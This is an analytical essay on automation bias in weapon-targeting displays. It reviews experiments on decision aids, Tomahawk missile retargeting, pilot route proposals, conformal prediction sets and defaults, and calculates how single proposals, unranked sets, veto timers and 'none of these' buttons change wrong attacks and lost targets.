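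H and F may not measure this danger at all. Suppose the software correctly boxes an enemy truck, and the operator approves an attack without noticing a family walking beside it. A test that scores only the boxed object would record this as an attack on a valid target. To measure what the boxes cause operators to miss, an experimenter also has to plant important objects that the software leaves unmarked, and make them rare enough that operators don't learn to look for them.

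### Automation bias without advice to act

In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) did not find that an aid that only named the problem produced much less automation bias than one that also gave advice. They had expected this difference, which should appear if advice is the main cause of the bias. In their first experiment, 56 engineering students supervised a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. When something broke, an alarm went off and the students had to find the cause and order the right repair.

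Each of the four groups had 14 students. One group worked without an aid. A second had an aid that only gave a diagnosis. The third group's aid also listed recommended actions, and the fourth group's aid did both and carried out the actions once the student confirmed them. The aid diagnosed 18 faults correctly and then got one wrong. The experimenters had told the students that the aid wasn't perfect and that they should check each diagnosis. The system's readings clearly contradicted the wrong one.

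| What the aid did | Students who followed the wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 6 of 14 (42.9%) |
| Diagnosis and recommended actions | 7 of 14 (50%) |
| Diagnosis, recommendations and automatic execution | 5 of 14 (35.7%) |

The differences were not statistically significant. In the group without an aid, 13 of the 14 students diagnosed the same fault correctly. This group had only the alarm, which is comparable to a mark showing that something is there. Errors increased greatly when the aid named the fault, but did not clearly increase further when it also recommended or carried out the response.

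A label such as "tank" could therefore be enough to make operators wrongly accept many targets, even on a display that never recommends an attack. But the study doesn't show that advice is harmless, because the recommended actions followed from the diagnosis, and a student who accepted a wrong diagnosis had already made the important mistake. On a targeting display, advice to attack involves much more than identifying the object, because even a correctly identified tank may be friendly.

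The groups were also small, and each student faced only one wrong diagnosis. With 14 people, a result of 50% has a margin of error of about 26 percentage points. Detecting a difference between 40% and 60% would usually take nearly 100 people in each group. Manzey and colleagues summarise two earlier studies with a similar task. In one, 21% of participants followed a wrong diagnosis, and in the other 75% did, so differences between experiments can be much larger than those in the table.

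More automation did change how the students worked. Those whose aid could carry out the repair took about 21 seconds to accept or replace a diagnosis, compared with about 28 seconds in the other two aided groups, although all three groups received the same diagnoses. They also skipped more of the checks on the most complicated faults. The aid also improved accuracy. In the three rounds with support, aided students diagnosed nearly all the ordinary faults correctly, compared with about 91% for unaided students.

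Of the 18 students who followed the wrong diagnosis, 11 had opened every reading they needed to discover the mistake. Students who caught it spent longer on each reading than usual, but those who missed it went through the readings at their normal pace. Manzey and colleagues call this "looking-but-not-seeing". A close-up like the one in Underdog's corner window lets an operator check a target, but some operators may look at the evidence of a mistake and still approve the attack.

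## The Tomahawk missile retargeting experiment

In the early 2000s, the U.S. Navy was developing the Tactical Tomahawk, a cruise missile that an operator could redirect after launch. In *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, Cummings and Guerlain tested how much the software should help the operator choose which missile to redirect. They compared a display that showed which missiles could reach a newly found target with one that also ranked those missiles. Someone else had already chosen the target, so the operator only had to choose the missile.

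The Navy expected to launch as many as 128 missiles in one strike. Some might circle until a new target appeared, such as an anti-aircraft launcher whose position was unknown until it began transmitting. Nobody had redirected Tomahawks in flight before, because earlier versions could not change course after launch. *The tactical Tomahawk conundrum*, a 2003 paper from the same project, explains that designers usually begin by studying the people who already do the work, which was impossible here.

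### Which part of the choice to automate

Cummings and Guerlain began with a decision ladder, a type of diagram that Jens Rasmussen introduced in 1976. It shows the steps in a decision and what the person knows after each one. For retargeting, the steps run from noticing the new target, through comparing the missiles, to sending the commands. If software takes over a step, the operator may miss something they would have learned by doing it.

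Finding candidate missiles seemed safe to automate. A missile needs the right warhead and enough fuel to reach the target, and an operator learns nothing useful from checking these requirements by hand for 128 missiles. Choosing the best candidate is harder to automate because it can depend on facts the software lacks. For example, an intelligence agency might expect another target to appear soon, or a missile's communications might be failing. An operator who simply accepts the software's choice may leave such facts out of the decision.

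### The paper matrix and its circles

Seventy University of Virginia undergraduates, all from a class on human-machine interfaces, trained for about an hour and a half, including six practice sessions. They then took a quiz on reading the display, and the experimenters excluded six who did poorly. The remaining 64 each made two retargeting decisions, about five minutes apart.

For each decision, the students heard a description of the situation, saw a map of missiles and targets on a projector screen, and received a decision matrix on paper. The matrix had a row for each missile and a column for each target:

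- A shaded cell with a "D" showed a missile's current target.
- A time in brackets meant that the missile could switch to that target, and showed how long the operator had left to decide.
- An empty cell meant that the missile could not switch to that target.

The new target had a red column. The manuscript's example has four missiles, three of which could reach the new target. The students circled their choice while classmates timed them with stopwatches.

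In one of the two trials, the matrix also had a small circle beside each candidate, black for the best fit with the new target and white for a poor fit. An algorithm calculated the fit from the time to impact, the priorities of the missile and the target, whether the missile could loiter, and how much loiter time it had left. The software in effect proposed the candidate with the darkest circle, although the others stayed in view.

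In the scenario with the circles, half of the students received intelligence that the algorithm could not take into account. This made the top-ranked missile the wrong choice, even though the algorithm had worked as designed. Cummings and Guerlain varied which display students saw first so that practice would not favour either one.

### Faster decisions, but not clearly better ones

| Comparison | Result | Statistics |
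|---|---|---|
| Decision time with and without circles | Faster with circles | F(1,62) = 37.1, p < .001 |
| Accuracy with and without circles | No significant difference | p = .222 |
| Accuracy with right and wrong recommendations | Lower when the recommendation was wrong | p = .024 |

The circles clearly saved time. They accounted for about 37% of the variation in decision times after adjusting for differences in students' general speed. If the savings followed a bell curve, these statistics imply that nearly four in five students decided faster with the circles. But Cummings and Guerlain don't report how many seconds the circles saved, so it's unclear whether the gain would matter in combat.

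The accuracy result is much less certain. The experiment did not detect a difference (p = .222), but it could have missed a real one. For example, if 24 students got exactly one of their two decisions right, 15 of them with the circles and 9 without, the test would give a p-value of about .22, even though accuracy was nine percentage points higher with the circles.

The overall result also depends on how often the experimenters made the recommendation wrong. Suppose students are right 75% of the time without circles, 88% with a right recommendation and 62% with a wrong one. If half the recommendations are wrong, as in this experiment, the circles don't change average accuracy. If only one in ten is wrong, they raise it to about 85%. The experiment therefore can't show whether a more reliable ranking would improve decisions overall.

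### Whether the circles caused the errors

Cummings and Guerlain conclude that the circles seem to create a bias and that designers should change or remove them. They acknowledge, though, that their accuracy tests don't establish cause and effect. The main problem is that students given a wrong recommendation also had an extra piece of intelligence to remember and weigh, which could have made the decision harder even without the circles.

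To separate the two explanations, an experimenter needs to know how well students do with the conflicting intelligence and no circles. Suppose 28 of 32 students choose correctly with a right recommendation and 20 of 32 with a wrong one. If 20 of 32 also choose correctly with the same intelligence but no circles, the intelligence was hard to use and the circles did no harm. If 28 do, the circles caused eight extra errors. The manuscript doesn't report this comparison. Its overall test of accuracy with and without circles combines the students who received right and wrong recommendations, so a benefit to one half could offset harm to the other.

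Students took about as long to decide when the recommendation was wrong as when it was right. They would probably have taken longer if the intelligence had made the problem much harder, so the result slightly favours the idea that some students followed the darkest circle without weighing the intelligence. Manzey's students who missed a wrong diagnosis also read the evidence at their normal pace. But the decision times are averages, so a few students who stopped to think could have offset others who decided quickly.

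Even if the circles did mislead people, lower accuracy with wrong recommendations wouldn't mean that the students were bad at spotting mistakes. If they chose the top-ranked missile every time they made an error with a wrong recommendation, the invented counts of 28 and 20 would give a d′ of about 1.5 and a c of about −0.4. Students with these scores would tell right recommendations from wrong ones fairly well but lean towards accepting, which could be reasonable if they expected the software to be right most of the time.

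### Problems with the accuracy tests

Cummings and Guerlain used McNemar's test for both accuracy comparisons. The test compares two yes-or-no results from the same people, using only the people whose results differ. It suits the comparison with and without circles because every student made a decision under both conditions.

The experimenters' test does not suit the comparison between right and wrong recommendations, because each student received only one or the other, and the manuscript does not explain how they paired results from different students. An ordinary chi-square test or Fisher's exact test would have been better. Their test would be valid if it compared the decisions of students who received wrong recommendations with the same students' unaided decisions, but the manuscript does not describe that comparison. The drop in accuracy may be real, but the p-value of .024 is a poor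 guide to the strength of the evidence.

Another account of the experiment differs from the manuscript on whether the experimenters split the participants into groups. The timing statistic, F(1,62), fits the manuscript's version because its second number is the number of participants minus the number of groups, which is 62 for 64 students in two groups.

The accounts also differ on which levels of automation the experiment compared. The manuscript calls the plain matrix level 1, meaning no help from the computer, and the circles level 2. Both labels look too low by the scale's definitions. The plain matrix already removes missiles that can't be used, and the darkest circle suggests one of the rest, which is closer to level 4. The description of the displays is therefore a better guide for designers than the level numbers.

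The estimates are also rough because each half had only 32 students. If 28 students in one half were right, the difference would be significant at the usual 5% level in a chi-square test only if 21 or fewer were right in the other half.

The experiment also needed one correct answer per scenario, even though Cummings and Guerlain describe the best missile as ambiguous and give that as one of their reasons for not automating the choice. When the recommendation was right, the correct answer was by definition the missile with the darkest circle, so a student who chose another missile for a defensible reason would have been marked wrong.

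### What paper forms and students can show

Paper was a sensible way to test the idea before anyone built the software. The students with and without circles had the same kind of matrix, so the experiment isolated the ranking fairly well. Cummings and Guerlain also cite research that found similar usability results with paper and computer prototypes. But that research concerned websites, and a paper matrix can't reproduce some of the pressures on a missile operator. Its printed deadlines do not count down, and no other messages arrive while the operator is deciding.

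Each student also made only one decision with the circles. An operator who used the display for months would learn how often its ranking was right and might become more trusting or more suspicious. One decision per student can't show whether a few people follow every recommendation or most people follow some of them.

Using students was partly unavoidable because no Tactical Tomahawk operators existed yet. The students could read the matrix, but they had no experience deciding which of several targets could wait. They were also studying human-machine interfaces, so some may have suspected that the experiment was about trusting the computer. After a later experiment on Tomahawk planning, Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues caution in *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support* that trained Navy planners might behave differently from their mostly student participants.

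### The design that followed

Cummings and Guerlain decided that the next prototype would find candidate missiles automatically but not rank them. The operator would see every missile that could reach the new target, with the time left to redirect each one, and choose without a recommendation. They presented this as a cautious starting point for a new weapon and planned to reconsider recommendations once they had seen how people used the prototype.

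That caution is reasonable even though the experiment is weak evidence that the circles caused errors. A wrong choice could waste a missile that cost about a million dollars, and the designers could add a ranking later. But without the circles, operators would lose the time they saved, which could matter when only a few minutes remain to redirect a missile. The experiment also didn't test the automatic filter. If the software wrongly left a cell empty, even a careful operator would have no reason to consider that missile.

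According to *The Need for Command and Control Instant Message Adaptive Interfaces* (Cummings, 2004), the prototype had two screens, one with a map and timelines and the other with the decision matrix and a chat box. In tests with 42 Navy personnel, many kept answering questions in the chat box when they should have been redirecting missiles, even though the experimenters had repeatedly told them that the chat was their lowest priority. Those who did this tended to perform worse overall (a correlation of about −0.29), although Cummings calls the analysis exploratory. The students with paper forms had no chat box to distract them. Such a distraction could change both how much an operator needs a recommendation and how carefully they check it.

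Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan, in *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations*, report that people controlling 16 missiles performed worse than those controlling 8 or 12. Jones and Guerlain (2004), in *Measuring the effectiveness of a "decision matrix" for missile retargeting decisions*, tested the same three numbers of missiles with 42 students, who worked either with or without the matrix. Jones and Guerlain confirmed that the matrix was useful but could not confirm the earlier estimates of how many missiles a person can handle. Neither result answers the question about the circles, which would require an experiment comparing ranked with unranked missiles.

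Later work on planning missile strikes didn't produce a simple rule against more automation. Cummings and colleagues report that, in early feedback on two displays for matching missiles to missions, military users found a detailed display with basic filtering too much work, but a graphical one with a search algorithm too sparse for them to understand the problem. Cummings and Bruni (2010), in *Human-Automation Collaboration in Complex Multivariate Resource Allocation Decision Support Systems*, compared three ways of sharing a planning task between people and software and found that none was clearly best.

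### What carries over to target boxes

A targeting recommendation can be wrong even when the software works perfectly, because the operator may have information that the software lacks. For example, an operator may have heard in a briefing that friendly troops captured a tank that morning. The display should help operators use such information before they approve an attack.

A display can also narrow the candidates without ranking them. The Wild Hornets' screen is similar to the Tomahawk matrix without circles, since it marks every detected person in the same green. But filtering is less dependable on a drone, because a detector has to estimate what an object is from a camera image, while Tomahawk software can calculate whether a missile has enough fuel. The case for automating filtering is therefore weaker for target boxes than for missiles.

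The experiment's numbers don't apply to judging objects in a video image, because the students compared times and priorities in a table. The consequences of an error also differ, since choosing the wrong missile may only waste a weapon or leave the missile's original target unhit.

*Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* (Cummings, 2006) argues that a weapon's display can become a "moral buffer", which lets operators feel that the computer made the decision and that they are less responsible for the result. If that is true, it could be a reason to avoid recommendations even where they improve accuracy. The experiment did not measure this effect. To do so, the experimenters would have had to ask the students how responsible they felt. Even then, it would have been a mild test, because the students were choosing between missiles for a target that somebody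 else had selected.

The students also had to choose a missile. They could reject the software's top-ranked candidate only by picking another, so the experiment did not test how a ranking affects an operator's willingness to refuse every candidate and call off the attack.

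## One recommended candidate or several unranked ones

The Tomahawk experiment compared ranked candidates with unranked ones, but its participants always saw several missiles. A targeting display can also show just one candidate, or every object the detector finds.

### Four displays

Suppose a drone's software detects six vehicles and rates one as the most likely match for the missile launcher the operator is looking for. The designer could display this result in at least four ways.

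| Display | What the operator sees | What the operator has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Single proposal | A box around the likeliest vehicle | Accept or refuse it |
| Ranked list | Several vehicles, numbered from likeliest to least likely | Accept the top one or work down the list |
| Unranked shortlist | The three likeliest vehicles, marked alike | Compare the three and pick one |
| Every detection boxed alike | All six vehicles, marked alike | Compare all six and pick one |

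The Wild Hornets' screen, with its uniform green silhouettes, belongs in the last row. The four displays look the same when the software detects only one object, so a designer can't rely on the shortlist to make operators compare candidates in every scene.

When the software recommends a single candidate, the operator only has to accept or reject it. The operator can do that after looking at one object, and an operator inclined to accept can do it without looking at all. When the display shows several unranked candidates, the operator has to find a reason to prefer one, which takes time. The operator also can't see which candidate the software calculated to be most likely, and so loses good advice if the software's ranking is usually right.

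H and F also no longer fully describe the results, because an operator can pick the wrong candidate from a set that contains the right one. An experimenter has to record how often the set contains a right candidate and how often operators pick it when it does.

### Pilots and poor flight plans

Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, studied how a ready-made proposal changes what people consider. Thirty airline pilots, averaging 9,300 hours of commercial flying, each had to reroute four flights around bad weather. Ten drew their own routes on a map, and the computer only worked out details such as fuel and arrival time. Another ten could also ask the computer for the shortest route within limits they set on turbulence and rain. For the last ten, the computer proposed a route as soon as the scenario began, but they could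 still draw or request others.

The third flight, from Cheyenne to San Antonio, was set up so that the computer would propose a risky route. The computer treated the weather forecast as certain, so it proposed an eastern route through a gap between two severe thunderstorms that could easily have merged. One of the ten pilots who drew their own routes chose that route, compared with three of the ten who could request a proposal and four of the ten who received it automatically.

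Layton and colleagues stress that the design could lead 40% of pilots to a poor plan, but one pilot in ten chose that plan without any suggestion. The paper reports no significance test for the difference. Fisher's exact test on one in ten against four in ten gives a p-value of about 0.30, so chance could explain the difference.

The first flight gives firmer evidence that proposals influence people. The computer's route passed just north of a storm, and nine of the ten pilots in each of the two groups with computer-generated routes chose it. Of the ten pilots who drew their own routes, only two chose that path, and six flew further north to leave a margin. The difference was significant (p < .004). The computer's route was reasonable, though, so accepting it wasn't a mistake.

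Pilots who drew a route had to choose it one leg at a time. They zoomed in on the point where the route turned south, saw how close it came to the storm, and considered what would happen if the forecast was wrong. Eighteen of the 20 pilots with computer-generated routes looked at the finished route on a national map and decided it was fine.

The pilots who accepted the bad route on the third flight did so after some deliberation. Nine of the ten pilots who received automatic proposals examined more than one type of route in detail, more than in either other group. Several of them produced a western route, found moderate turbulence near its end and rejected it for that reason alone. They then accepted the computer's route without considering how uncertain the forecast around it was. A second candidate therefore gives little protection if the operator looks for faults in it and accepts the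 machine's proposal by default.

Proposals also helped. On the second flight, four of the ten pilots who drew their own routes went south, which used about 3% more fuel and took eight minutes longer. Three of those four had not looked at the winds. Of the other 20 pilots, 19 chose the better northern route.

Layton and colleagues suggest that the computer could instead show the best route of each kind, such as one north of the storm and one south, and let the pilot choose. They did not test this. The idea is useful for a shortlist because the candidates would differ in a way that matters. An operator would have much less to compare if the display marked three trucks in the same convoy.

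### Ranked options in a targeting task

Ericka Rovira, Kathleen McGarry and Raja Parasuraman published an experiment in 2007 that was closer to weapons work. Eighteen people decided which friendly unit should fire at which enemy unit in a "sensor to shooter" simulation. They worked without help, with an aid that only organised information, or with one of three decision aids, which ranged from a list of options to a single recommendation.

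Reliable aids made decisions faster. When a usually reliable aid gave wrong advice, accuracy fell more with each of the three decision aids than with the information aid. The information aid also did harm when the aids were wrong more often. Because the problem was not confined to single proposals, a designer can't assume that replacing a recommendation with a ranked list will remove it. With only 18 participants, the experiment is weak evidence about which of the three decision aids was safest.

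A related study kept the recommendation but gave the operator more context. In *Displaying Contextual Information Reduces the Costs of Imperfect Decision Automation*, 17 participants redirected surveillance assets with an aid that was right 80% of the time. Correct recommendations improved coverage compared with manual work, and wrong ones reduced performance. The loss was smaller when the display also showed the conditions that affected a recommendation's reliability. A drone display could similarly show the age of the sighting on which a proposal is based.

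### Prediction sets

A shortlist that always has three candidates is simple, but it may be too long when the picture is clear and too short when it isn't. Conformal prediction, a statistical method, varies the length by showing every label that the machine cannot rule out at an error rate chosen in advance. The resulting list is called a prediction set. Its candidates are usually different labels for one object, such as "tank" and "tractor", rather than different objects on the screen.

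For an error rate of 10%, the common version works like this:

1. Collect some labelled images that played no part in training the software, say 99.
2. For each image, take the score that the software gave to the correct label and subtract it from 1. A high result means that the software did badly on that image.
3. Sort the 99 results from lowest to highest and take the 90th as the cut-off.
4. For a new image, do the same subtraction for every possible label, and show each label whose result is no higher than the cut-off.

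If the cut-off is 0.85, the set includes every label with a score of at least 0.15. An image that scores 0.60 for "tank", 0.30 for "tractor" and 0.10 for "truck" produces the set "tank, tractor". One that scores 0.95 for "tank" produces a set containing only "tank".

The method works because the new image's correct label is equally likely to fall into any of the 100 possible positions among the 99 sorted results, if the new image is of the same kind as the old ones. Ninety of those positions are within the cut-off, so the set contains the correct label 90% of the time, a percentage called the set's coverage. The scores don't need to be accurate for this to hold, although bad scores produce long sets.

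Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, point out that the guarantee applies only to the average over many images. Coverage could therefore be 97% for tanks in the open and 70% for tanks under trees. The guarantee also fails if conditions in the field change after step 1.

The number of images matters too. With 99 images, the true coverage of a set meant to reach 90% will usually be between 83% and 95%, depending on which images the designer collected. *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (2025) warns that because the guarantee, in its usual form, holds for a sample of any size, it may encourage inexperienced clinicians to rely on samples that are too small.

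A prediction set does not show which of its members is most likely. Hullman and colleagues describe some people who form their own judgement and then check whether it is in the set, and others who consider only the labels in the set. This difference could matter when operators use a targeting display, because those who start with their own judgement have at least looked at the image before the software narrows their choice.

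Hullman and colleagues also describe a cautious strategy of choosing the action whose worst possible result is least bad. An operator who followed it would not attack an object whose prediction set was "tank, ambulance", even if the ambulance was unlikely. This may be the best use of prediction sets in targeting, because an operator shown only the label "tank" would not have known that the object might be an ambulance.

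Even with a 95% coverage guarantee, though, fewer than 95% of attacks could be right under such a rule. Suppose the software examines 100 objects and the correct label is missing from five of the sets. If only 20 sets contain only military labels, all five mistakes could be among those 20, and a quarter of the attacks would then hit something other than what the labels listed.

### What happened when people used them

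Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, tested unranked sets with 450 people in their main experiment. Participants named objects in pictures shown for 0.22 seconds, identified emotions in online comments, or classified names in sentences. For each task, 50 people worked without help, 50 saw the software's three most likely labels, and 50 saw a prediction set of varying length. The display didn't rank or score the labels, but it showed the chance that the set contained the right answer. Cresswell and colleagues matched the two kinds of set so that this chance was about the same for both.

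People shown the variable sets were more accurate than people shown three labels on all three tasks (p = .01, .02 and .0008). They also did better than people without help. In the emotion task, accuracy was 59.1% with variable sets and 55.4% with three labels. The variable sets averaged between 1.7 and 2.5 labels, and people did best on sets that contained only one. Part of the benefit of an unranked set therefore came from cases where it held a single proposal.

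No group saw a single proposal every time, but the software's accuracy gives a rough comparison. In the emotion task, its likeliest label was right 67.2% of the time. A person who always accepted that label would have scored eight percentage points higher than the average person given a variable set. The right answer was in the set 91.8% of the time, so participants chose it in at most 64% of those cases. The software alone was also better than people with sets at classifying names, but people were better at recognising objects.

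Participants chose a label from the variable set about as often as the set contained the right answer, 92% of the time in the emotion task. Cresswell and colleagues suggest that varying the set's length may help people see when to trust it. The similar overall rates can't show this, because they could occur even if people often trusted the wrong sets.

Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, did test a display with a single proposal. They divided 600 people equally among four displays: no help, the most likely label with its score, the ten most likely labels with their scores, and a prediction set. Each person labelled 16 images, choosing from 1,000 labels. Twelve of the images had heavy artificial blur, snow or frost, which the software had not been calibrated for.

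On ordinary images, prediction sets led to lower accuracy than the displays with one or ten labels. On degraded images they gave some advantage, especially when the sets were short. The images that Zhang and colleagues selected help explain both results. For the 20 easiest ordinary images, the likeliest label was always right, so a set could only add distractions. For the 20 hardest degraded images, the likeliest label was right only once. The list of ten contained the right label for eight of these images, while the prediction set contained it for 18.

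This suggests that a single proposal is better while the detector works well and that a set becomes more useful when the detector fails. The evidence for an unranked display is only indirect, because Zhang and colleagues sorted the labels in each set by the software's confidence. Also, only the single proposal came with a score.

According to Zhang and colleagues, an earlier comparison by Babbar and colleagues found that people trusted prediction sets more than single labels and thought them more useful. The comparison had 15 people in each group, too few to detect a likely difference in accuracy.

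### A break-even calculation

An invented example shows how well operators have to use a set before it is worth having. Suppose a single proposal is right 80% of the time. Operators accept 95% of the right proposals, and they repair 30% of the wrong ones, meaning that they refuse the proposal and find the right answer themselves. The share of correct decisions is

0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.30 = 0.82

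Suppose an unranked set of three contains the right answer 95% of the time. To be right 82% of the time overall, operators would have to pick that answer in about 86% of those cases (0.82 ÷ 0.95).

*Probing, Fusion, and Trustworthiness* (2026), a study of cancer classification, uses the term "rescue rate" for the share of the machine's wrong first choices where the set still contains the right answer. If the set in this example always includes the machine's first choice, it contains the right answer for 15 of the 20 wrong proposals, a rescue rate of 75%. This rate doesn't measure whether the operator picks the right answer. *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (2025) models two extreme users, who give the upper and lower limits on accuracy here. A user who always recognized the right answer when it was in the set would be right 95% of the time, while one who picked at random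 from the three options would be right 32% of the time.

Signal detection theory gives an idea of how hard 86% is. If operators accept every wrong proposal that they don't repair, then H is 95%, F is 70% and d′ is about 1.1. Suppose they have the same sensitivity when they compare three candidates and pick the one that gives the strongest impression. The share of correct picks is then

∫ φ(x − d′) × Φ(x)² dx

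where φ(x) is the height of the bell curve at x and Φ(x) is the area to its left. For a d′ of 1.1, this comes to about two-thirds. Operators would make about 64 correct decisions out of 100 with the set, compared with 82 with the single proposal. They would need a d′ of about 2 to break even.

The gap arises because the unranked set doesn't show that one of the three candidates has an 80% chance of being right. Comparing candidates side by side may improve sensitivity, but in this example the improvement would have to be large to close the gap.

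The result depends on the assumptions:

| Assumptions | Correct with a single proposal | Correct picks needed from the set |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 82% | 86% |
| Operators repair 60% of wrong proposals | 88% | 93% |
| The proposal is right only 60% of the time | 69% | 73% |

The last row assumes the set still contains the right answer 95% of the time, roughly as it did where Zhang and colleagues found an advantage for sets. In the emotion task of Cresswell and colleagues, participants would have needed to pick correctly in 73% of the cases where the answer was in the set to match the software's first choice, but they managed at most 64%.

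Counting correct decisions also doesn't show how many errors lead to attacks on the wrong object. With the single proposal, 14 of the 18 errors are wrong acceptances. The other four are refusals of a correct proposal, which may end without an attack. If operators must pick something from the set, all 18 errors are attacks on the wrong object. To limit wrong attacks to 14, operators would have to pick correctly in about 91% of cases rather than 86%.

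### Clutter, delay and hidden rankings

Sets get longer when the image is poor and the operator may already be struggling. For the 20 hardest degraded images used by Zhang and colleagues, the sets averaged about 60 labels. On a drone's video image, 60 boxes would cover much of what the operator needs to see. When Cresswell and colleagues lengthened the sets in the emotion task from an average of 2.5 labels to 2.8 without changing the software, accuracy fell from 59.1% to 56.9%. The drop was in the expected direction, but they did not test whether it could be due to chance.

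The evidence is mixed on whether showing several candidates slows people down. Participants in Zhang's experiment took slightly longer with ten labels or a prediction set than with one label or none. In the experiment by Cresswell and colleagues, participants responded fastest on average with variable sets on two tasks and without help on the third. Neither experiment had a deadline. An operator who is about to lose the video link may have time to check only one of three objects properly, and rushing to compare all three could be worse than checking just one.

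A display can also favour one candidate when its designers did not intend it to. A list has to put one candidate at the top. On a video image, a tight box around a nearby truck is larger than one around a distant truck, and an object in the middle of the screen is closer to the cross-hairs. If operators tend to pick the largest box or the one nearest the cross-hairs, the display in effect ranks the candidates by size or position. This is worse than the software's ranking because size and position have nothing to do with which object is the right target.

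Markers of equal size would remove one of these cues. The software could also shuffle a list, but it can't move objects in a video image. An experimenter could instead show the same objects at different sizes and positions and test whether operators' choices change. A cursor that starts on one candidate influences the choice more strongly, because that candidate is already selected.

### When every candidate is wrong

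Showing three candidates doesn't help if none of them is correct. Layton and colleagues warn that people may fixate on the computer's alternatives and fail to notice that all of them are poor. A "none of these" button could help, although the largest experiment on prediction sets seems at first to be evidence against adding one.

Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, collected 194,407 answers from 2,751 people who sorted pictures into 16 classes with help from a system that suggested a set of labels for each picture. The strict version required people to choose a label from the set, while the instructions in the lenient version encouraged this but allowed other labels. People were more accurate with the strict version. Evidently, people using the lenient version lost more right answers by choosing outside the set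 than they gained.

The strict version guarantees an error whenever the right label is missing from the set. In *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024) examine cases where a person would have been right alone but fails because they must choose from the set. They found that designs that cause less of this harm also give up some accuracy. *Conformal Set-based Human-AI Complementarity with Multiple Experts* (2025) considers several experts who each choose from a set, usually with a majority vote to settle the answer, but the vote still can't produce the right label if it is missing from every expert's set.

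The lenient version also differs from a "none of these" option on a weapon. In the picture experiment, every picture had a correct class, and a person who went outside the set had to name one. An operator who presses "none of these" doesn't have to find another target, and the attack doesn't happen, which is the correct outcome in many scenes.

In the break-even example, five of 100 sets contain no right answer, and operators who must choose make 82 correct picks and 18 wrong ones. Suppose that with the button, they refuse three of the five bad sets and ten of the other 95. Without the button, they would have picked correctly in six of those ten sets and wrongly in four. Wrong attacks therefore fall from 18 to 11, but six valid targets are lost. An experiment that counted only correct picks would show a drop from 82 to 76, making the display without the button look better. If a wrong attack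 is even slightly worse than a lost target, the button is an improvement.

A button for rejecting the whole set brings back the yes-or-no question that an unranked set was supposed to avoid. An experimenter can find out whether the button helps operators recognize bad sets or only makes them more cautious by including sets with and without a valid target and comparing how often operators reject each kind. Experiments in which every set contains a valid target can't test the button's effect on recognizing bad sets.

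Software can also withhold a recommendation. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) reports an experiment in which 259 clinicians worked alone, with every AI prediction, or with potentially harmful predictions withheld. Withholding them reduced the harm from automation bias overall but increased false negatives, where clinicians missed something that was there. The experimenters used the patients' true diagnoses to decide what to withhold, but a detector in the field would have to rely on its own uncertain scores.

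Operators need a "none of these" option all the more because a detector can propose only the classes on its list. If "tractor" is not among the seven target types that the ZIR module recognises, no set can contain it, however low the designer sets the error rate. Coverage measured on images of the seven known types does not apply to a tractor, and an operator who must pick from the set can only mislabel it.

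## Preselected candidates and the power to veto

People use the word "default" for three arrangements on a targeting display. A candidate can already be selected when the screen opens, so the operator only has to confirm it. One button can approve a batch of candidates. Or an attack can proceed automatically unless the operator vetoes it in time.

### What happens when the operator does nothing

| | Preselected candidate | Batch approval | Veto |
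|---|---|---|---|
| The operator stays silent | No attack | No attack | The attack goes ahead |
| The operator presses the button without looking | Attack on the preselected candidate | Attacks on every candidate in the batch | The attack stops |
| The link fails before the operator answers | No attack | No attack | Depends on where the countdown runs |

The outcome in the last cell also depends on how the drone is designed to handle a lost link. If the countdown runs on the drone, the attack goes ahead and nobody can stop it, whereas a drone that needs a live signal to proceed when the countdown ends will not attack.

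Suppose operators leave 30% of proposals unanswered because they are busy or the link drops. When they do answer, they accept 80% of correct proposals and 40% of wrong ones. The results below assume the software makes 100 proposals, ten of them wrong.

| | Wrong objects attacked | Valid targets lost |
|---|---|---|
| Operators answer every time | 4 | 18 |
| 30% unanswered, approval required | 2.8 | 39.6 |
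| 30% unanswered, veto required | 5.8 | 12.6 |

The operators judge targets equally well in all three rows. Calculating d′ from the attacks alone would give three different values, so a test has to record unanswered proposals separately.

Of the 30 unanswered proposals, 27 are right and three are wrong. Letting them go ahead does less harm than stopping them only if a wrong attack is less than nine times as bad as a lost valid target. This assumes unanswered proposals are as reliable as the rest, which is doubtful if operators hesitate most over unclear images.

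Batch approval can make a single wrong candidate hard to catch and reject. If each of ten candidates has a 90% chance of being right and the errors are independent, only 35% of batches contain no mistake. An operator who spends 20 seconds on a batch has an average of two seconds per candidate. If the display doesn't allow the operator to remove individual candidates, the operator can stop one wrong attack only by rejecting the nine correct candidates too. In practice the errors may cluster, because a detector that classifies one decoy as a tank will probably misclassify the decoy beside it too. The mistakes would then be concentrated in fewer batches, with several in each.

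### Why people keep the default

Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues (2019), in *When and Why Defaults Influence Decisions*, pooled 58 studies with 73,675 participants. On average, making an option the default shifted choices towards it by 0.68 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.83). A shift of that size would raise the share of people choosing an option from 50% to about 75%.

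The results varied widely around that average. Several studies found no significant effect, and in two the default made people less likely to choose the preselected option. Effects were larger for consumer choices and smaller for environmental ones. They were also larger when people took the default as a recommendation or the status quo.

These studies measured how many people chose an option, not how many chose correctly. A default that pushed operators equally towards right and wrong proposals would change c but not d′. If operators accepted 75% of right proposals and 45% of wrong ones, a shift of 0.68 would raise those shares to about 91% and 71%. With ten wrong proposals in every 100, they would reject about 8 valid targets instead of 22.5, but attack about 7 wrong objects instead of 4.5. These figures are only an illustration, because choosing a pension or a product is very different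 from approving an attack.

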